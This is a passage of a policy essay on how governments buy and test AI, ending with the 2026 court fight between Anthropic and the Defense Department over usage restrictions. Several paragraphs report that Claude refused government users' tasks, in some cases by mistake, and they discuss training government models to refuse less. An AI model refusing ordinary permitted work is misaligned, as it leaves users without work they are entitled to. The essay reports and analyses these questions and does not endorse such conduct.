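Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. Some answers, such as one that mentioned "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", could have described almost any product.

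The FactSheets were weakest on performance for a buyer trying to judge quality. Of the 39, 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. Others gave a number but didn't describe the test. One vendor reported 90 percent accuracy "based on internal testing". None used a public data set, so buyers couldn't compare products. A few vendors answered the performance question with business figures, such as a 70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time.

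The interviews suggest that vendors treated FactSheets, which the coalition publishes in a searchable registry, partly as advertising. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. The coalition mostly checks that the answers are complete, not that they are accurate.

In theory, vendors with good results should publish them, and buyers should assume the worst about vendors that don't. That works only if buyers can tell a meaningful figure from a meaningless one and care about the difference. Some officials in the study said agencies might lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers. A city finance specialist said they wanted to know how the product solved the problem, not how it worked.

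The sample is small and consists of companies that chose to deal with the coalition. The scores measure what vendors wrote, and some may have tested thoroughly but kept the results private. The researchers took part in the coalition's meetings throughout the project, which helped them understand the form but also gave them a stake in its success. Still, they advised agencies to use FactSheets to start a conversation with a vendor and to rely on audits, pilots or system tests for technical evaluation.

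Contracts do little to fill the gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* analyzes AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It classifies 77 percent of their provisions as boilerplate, 5.3 percent as dealing with transparency and 2.4 percent as dealing with fairness and accountability. These percentages count provisions regardless of their strength, so one strong testing requirement in a 50-clause contract would make up only 2 percent of it.

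The same analysis found a median value of about $1 million in a separate collection of more than 600 state AI contracts. A $500,000 test would raise the cost of a contract that size by half. States often share contracts, with one state negotiating terms that others adopt. They could also split the cost of a test, but each of them takes on the risk if nobody tests the product.

### The vendors' side

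Vendors have reasonable objections to demands for more testing and disclosure. Their methods may be their main advantage over competitors, and documents they give to a government can become public. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that its methods were "our edge", and another said that whatever a company puts on the form "could get right into your competitor's hands".

Many vendors also can't answer every question. A company that builds a permit-review tool on another company's model doesn't know how the developer trained that model. Some vendors suggested adding standard options to the FactSheet for the most common models.

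These arguments explain missing technical details better than they explain missing results. An accuracy figure reveals little about how a product works, although a poor one can help a rival win the sale. Testing a product on an agency's own cases doesn't require seeing the vendor's prompts or code. Most of the vendors interviewed supported more rigorous evaluation, partly because it would help them stand out from competitors.

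Cost is a more serious problem for small firms. Eight of the nine vendor representatives interviewed worked at companies with 50 employees or fewer, and many companies of that size could not afford a $500,000 test. If agencies required such a test of bidders, they could end up with a few large suppliers.

Duplicated tests raise the cost further. Suppose 20 agencies buy the same product and each requires its own $100,000 test. The tests would cost $2 million in total. One shared test for $500,000, plus a $30,000 check at each agency on its own records, would cost $1.1 million. FedRAMP already lets agencies reuse cloud security reviews, and vendors can reasonably argue that agencies should also reuse tests of a model's general abilities. Each agency would still need its own check, because a model that does well on average may do badly on that agency's records.

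### When the tester has something to gain

A company that tests its own product risks losing a sale if it reports a fault. An outside tester faces a similar problem if the developer chooses and pays it. Suppose a testing firm earns $100,000 in profit per job and expects four more jobs from the same developer. A harsh report puts $400,000 of profit at risk, while a lenient one costs the firm nothing unless somebody later discovers what it missed.

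The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on evaluations by AI companies or by assessors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators, so that their income would not depend on pleasing the developer.

Business partnerships also create conflicts of interest. A consulting firm might advise an agency on which of two models to buy while expecting to earn $2 million from installing one and nothing from installing the other. Federal contracting rules have long required safeguards when a company would evaluate its own products or a competitor's, but a partnership can be harder for officials to spot, especially if it begins after the firm wins the evaluation work.

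The simplest safeguard is to bar the tester from later work on the system. But few firms know enough about AI to test it well, and many of those also sell it or work for companies that do. A strict rule could leave an agency with an independent tester that doesn't understand the product. An agency can let experienced firms with ties to the industry compete if it requires them to disclose those ties, supplies the test cases itself and has its own staff recheck a sample of the answers.

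Companies that test AI systems can have financial ties to the companies that build them. Scale sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, and Meta, which develops AI models, bought a 49 percent stake in it in 2025. In October 2026, Scale released a benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Meta's stake gives the government a reason to check the questions and scoring itself, though it doesn't show that the benchmark favors Meta.

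### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created an independent testing office in the Defense Department in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun, which had failed tests. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions, and its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Program managers answer for cost and schedule, which are easy to measure, while the testing office concentrates on whether the weapon works.

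On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he cited a review that had identified "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He estimated savings of $300 million a year. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office went from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30.

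GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that authorized civilian positions had recovered to 45 by January 2026. Its breakdown by team shows 89 positions before the cut, not 126, so the size of the reduction depends on which staff are counted.

The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Even so, the number of programs per civilian position rose from about two to nearly six before the partial recovery. The staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

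Staff cuts don't explain all of the drop in the number of programs on the list. Some programs left because they had finished testing, and others because the department canceled or merged them. GAO's evidence of increased risk comes largely from the remaining staff, who have an interest in a bigger office. They warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but GAO did not identify a case where this had happened.

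Hegseth has defended taking more risk in development. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in a speech quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). This argument has some force because troops who wait for a new weapon have to fight with an old one. Testers may also ask for too much testing, since they are blamed for faults they miss but not for delays they cause. If the $500,000 test in the earlier example delayed a system worth $300,000 a month by six months, it would cost $2.3 million in total and save only $1.6 million.

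That is a reason to weigh each test against the delay it causes, and doing this well takes experienced staff. In an August 2026 letter, a group of lawmakers complained that the department had provided no analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also objected that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31. Those reports let outsiders learn about faults that neither the contractor nor the program office had much reason to publicize.

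The lawmakers pointed out that Congress had since required the department to request enough money for the office to do its job. They also cited a GAO finding that the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programs on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route. Some of the office's staff worried that the military services could use that route to avoid certain tests.

The office oversees weapon programs, so the cuts matter more for AI in weapons, such as targeting software, than for office chatbots. The department also needs to change when it tests. In December 2025, GAO found that the department's policies for its two main routes for buying weapons mostly failed to reflect good practices such as involving testers early. The department agreed and plans to revise the policies by the end of 2026. Early involvement is especially useful for AI because testers can help choose realistic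 data before a contractor trains its model.

### Government tests of commercial models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main federal body for testing commercial AI. According to GAO, it plans to evaluate the security of AI systems with other agencies and companies and to develop methods that others can use. Testing centrally can save money. If 24 agencies each paid $500,000 to test the same model for the same weakness, they would spend $12 million to learn what one test could show.

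Companies have little incentive to pay for such tests if the results might put buyers off, so it matters how much access the government gets. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the National Security Agency has a key role in a new federal program for testing models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The program is voluntary, so a company that expects bad results can stay out. Agencies could discourage companies from staying out by asking for test results before they buy.

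NIST has also started a program that grades models on data it provides only for testing (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Withholding the test data from developers makes it harder for them to train a model on the answers. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). Public safety is the closest of these to ordinary government work, but a good score there wouldn't show that a model can process benefit claims.

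Smith (2026), in *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*, reports that the Commerce Department's National AI Center plans to work with GSA on evaluating AI for government use. If they published results for the models on GSA's contracts, a small agency could rule out a weak product without paying for a full test. It would still have to test the remaining products on its own cases.

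## Who decides how purchased AI may be used?

A test can show an agency how well a model does a job, but it can't settle whether the agency may use the model for that job. In a contract, the agency can set rules for how the supplier handles the agency's data and when it must report a fault, and the supplier can forbid certain uses of its product. In 2026, two of Anthropic's restrictions on use led to a court fight with the Defense Department. The case files are the best public record of a dispute between a government buyer and an AI supplier over use.

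### How a supplier limits what customers do

Anthropic limits the use of its model Claude in several ways, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It trains the model to refuse some requests. On the commercial version, it runs software that detects harmful activity and sometimes blocks it. Customers also agree to a usage policy that lists forbidden uses.

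The Defense Department began using Claude in 2024, and since March 2025 it has had special versions called Claude Gov, which it uses through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for those versions was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would choose and strike a target without a person making the decision.

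Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two restrictions. It could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after handing it over. It relied on the department's own officers and lawyers to follow the policy, and would probably have learned of a breach only from someone else.

### From a contract negotiation to a blacklist

In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Such a term leaves the department to judge what the law allows, though it doesn't make illegal uses legal.

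Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said the department had many other vendors. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

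Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out where necessary. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The formal determination followed on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received its letter of designation that day. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove the company's products from all systems within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts with suppliers.

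### What the removal showed about switching

Civilian agencies moved within days. GSA pulled Anthropic's models from USAi on February 27, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub", meaning a subcontractor. Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week.

Turning off a hosted chatbot is easy, but the people who used it still need another way to do their work. The Department of Health and Human Services said it would disable Claude, and on March 2 told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it did not yet know what depended on Claude.

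Judge Rita Lin in California halted the bans on March 26 with a preliminary injunction, and several civilian customers came back or never fully left. By October, the health department was planning its new contract with Anthropic. But Anthropic did lose some business for good, as far as the record shows, when a partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

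The military side is harder to follow. Lin's injunction let the department switch to other suppliers by lawful means. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which the department had made under a different law. The 180 days would have run out in early September. The California order does not include the number of systems that staff had cleared or the total cost. The status of the contracts is also disputed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the department canceled them, but government lawyers argued in California that agencies had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

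The best evidence on the difficulty of switching is therefore still contractors' statements to reporters in the spring that certifying a replacement and rebuilding their tools would be slow. The department found a willing supplier almost immediately, since OpenAI announced a deal with it at about the time of the break.

In April, Anthropic gave government partners access to Mythos, a new model it was using for cybersecurity. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying it. The agency apparently wanted the new model's capabilities, even though the department was removing another Anthropic model at the time.

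Contractors bore part of the cost. Trade associations told the court that their members had to reengineer products to keep defense contracts. A firm with a fixed-price contract has to absorb that cost unless the contracting officer orders a change and agrees to a higher price.

Some firms had reason to go further than the law required. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that Justice Department lawyers said the California designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even as a general tool for writing defense software. But after the appeals court ruled in September, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

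That advice makes financial sense. Suppose a contractor earns $30 million a year from defense work and would pay $200,000 to replace Claude. If it sees a 1 percent chance that keeping Claude would cost it the defense work, its expected loss is $300,000, so it switches.

### Two laws and two rulings

Two courts reviewed the exclusion because the department had used two laws. A 2010 law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers information technology at federal agencies and sends challenges straight to the appeals court. Anthropic sued under both laws on March 9. It won the case under the 2010 law on August 27 and lost the other, by two votes to one, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on September 25.

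| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage the law covers | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Was Claude a risk? | No more than any other AI model | Yes, because the department could not be sure it would perform as needed |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to the company | Should have come before the designation | Prompt notice and a chance to object afterwards were enough |
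| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful |

Lin agreed that the department could choose any AI vendor but objected to the penalties. The department's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it had no means of doing so, and then argued that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many software vendors could do the same and that the department tests each new version before using it.

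She also found that the department had skipped required steps. The law allows exclusion only if less intrusive measures won't work, and requires the secretary to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth's letters to Congress discussed none. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company, so he had a reason to see risk in its refusal to make concessions.

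Lin rejected some of Anthropic's arguments, including its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and cleared several agencies that had taken only interim measures or none. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with the company.

The appeals court's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, gave more weight to what Claude might refuse to do. They noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model and that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". They also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation.

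Lin had considered similar incidents and found little to suggest sabotage. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had run into refusals in 2025 because it was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive, talking with a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but the company took no action, and Amodei told the department he had no objection. The majority instead asked whether the department could count on Claude, a much easier standard for the government to meet.

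That standard also applies beyond Anthropic. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, and Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted. Both remarks would apply to any large language model the department buys.

The evidence about the department's motive fits both rulings. Anthropic's refusal and its public criticism came in the same statement, so the timing can't show which provoked the response. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The insults in Trump's and Hegseth's posts support Lin's reading, but the department had already threatened the designation in a meeting about the contract term, before Amodei's statement.

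### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had strongly criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented in the appeals court over whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. The definition lists sabotage, malicious functions and data theft, then adds "or otherwise manipulate". If that phrase covers an openly stated refusal, the law reaches ordinary contract disputes, but not if it covers only acts like the others on the list.

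Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law where the earlier one said "an adversary", which suggests that Congress wanted the law to apply more broadly.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice the law requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has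 reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. While the request is pending, the department may keep Claude out of its supply chain.

### Who should draw the line

The government argues that elected leaders and the officers who answer to them should decide how the military uses lawful tools. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company, and a commander can't wait for a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. Michael said Anthropic had offered in December 2025 to let officials call for an exception to its restrictions in real time, which would still have required the company's permission during an operation. If the military combines several companies' models in one system, officers would also have to keep track of each company's list of forbidden uses.

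Thayer (2026) filed a brief supporting the department and makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. His argument is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else. It is a weaker reason to bar the supplier from other companies' defense work, and no reason to bar contractors from buying its products for their private customers.

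Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons resembles an ordinary product warning. An engine maker tells buyers the temperature above which its engine may fail, and an AI company may likewise know where its model fails. Without a warning, the buyer would have to find out through expensive testing or in combat. By restricting such uses, the supplier gives the agency information that suppliers usually have reason to hide.

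The two sides could have settled that part of the dispute without a ban if Anthropic had listed the uses for which it guaranteed Claude's performance and let the department use it for anything else at its own risk. The department would have kept its freedom of action, and the company would not have been responsible for failures it had predicted. Such a list would not have satisfied Amodei on surveillance, where his concern was that Claude might work too well. Whether to allow that surveillance is a question of public policy, and an AI company has no special authority to decide it for the country.

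Congress can limit how agencies use purchased AI, and OpenAI's quick arrival is the strongest argument for doing so. When one supplier refuses a use, the military can turn to another, so the refusal may change only who provides the AI. A law would bind every agency and supplier, so a company that supported the limit would no longer lose business to rivals that didn't. It could also give rights to people under surveillance, who aren't parties to the contract.

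But legislation takes time, and until Congress acts, an "any lawful use" term means that laws older than the technology determine how it may be used. Supporters of contract restrictions can reasonably see them as a stopgap. These restrictions offer little protection if the supplier can't see how its model is used, but they do force the government and the supplier to air their disagreement before the use begins.

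### What other suppliers will learn

The episode raises the price of refusing a government demand. Suppose a company earns $20 million a year from defense contracts and $400 million from other customers, and would give up as much as $50 million a year to keep a restriction it believes in. If refusal costs only the defense contracts, the company keeps the restriction. Now suppose refusal might also lead to a blacklist that drives away a quarter of its other business, worth $100 million. Its expected loss is

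$20 million + (chance of a blacklist × $100 million)

and the company drops the restriction once it puts that chance above 30 percent. The threat can therefore change suppliers' behavior even if the government rarely carries it out.

In a lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that full enforcement would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and billions of dollars in total revenue in 2026, but the injunction kept that estimate from being tested. Government lawyers pointed to reports that the company's revenue kept growing in the spring, although Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was already in force. A developer with millions of private customers can probably survive a blacklist that would destroy a small firm selling mainly to the military.

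Suppliers may also become quieter. If Lin is right that the department was punishing criticism, the safest way to refuse is in private, and Congress and the public would hear less about what AI companies think their models can't do safely. In a brief, 38 employees of AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill" professional debate. If the appeals court is right that the company lost its contracts for refusing a term, refusing politely would not have saved them.

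Employees push in the other direction. Google left the Maven program in 2018 after its staff protested, and OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in this case. An AI company that drops a safeguard to please the military may lose engineers who are harder to replace than a contract.

The appeals court's ruling may most affect the safeguards trained into models. The majority counted Claude's refusals as evidence that the department could not rely on it, so a supplier now has a reason to train a government version that refuses less. That would help where the refusals are mistakes, as with the disease researchers' prompts. But the same training could remove refusals that would have stopped an official from misusing the system, and the agency might never notice. Agencies could handle unwanted refusals more precisely by testing for them before accepting a system and asking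 the supplier to correct particular failures.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk. That uncertainty also hurts the government, because a company that can't tell which disagreements might get it blacklisted may charge more or sell only to private customers. The department already has trouble attracting commercial AI firms.

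### Can purchasing power replace regulation?

Contract terms are a tempting substitute for law because officials can write them quickly, without a vote in Congress. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration used them to demand ideological neutrality from chatbots and to remove suppliers' restrictions on military use. A later administration could use them to require those restrictions, and suppliers would then have to rewrite their policies each time a new administration changed the terms.

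Contract terms have lasted for decades in some fields. In 1965 President Johnson ordered federal contractors not to discriminate in hiring, and the resulting rules covered companies employing a large share of American workers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his second day in office, but employment discrimination remained illegal under the Civil Rights Act of 1964. If a limit on AI existed only in contracts, no law would preserve it once the contract terms were removed.

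Purchasing power also gives the government little leverage over companies that sell mostly to private customers. They can decline its terms unless it also threatens their private business. Lin's ruling limits the government's ability to make that threat. She held that the government acted as a sovereign rather than a customer when it ordered a boycott, so it could not claim the extra freedom courts allow a buyer in dealing with its contractors.

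Contracts work better as a form of regulation where the government is the main or only customer, as with targeting software. The department could require every supplier to build such software so that a person must approve each strike, and refuse to pay for any system that doesn't meet this requirement. But it would then be regulating itself, and the officials who wrote the requirement could waive it. In the Anthropic dispute, the supplier had a reason to insist on the limits but could not see whether the department kept to them. An inspector general or a congressional committee could get the access needed to check, but a contract can't give them the power to enforce a limit that the department and its supplier have agreed to drop.
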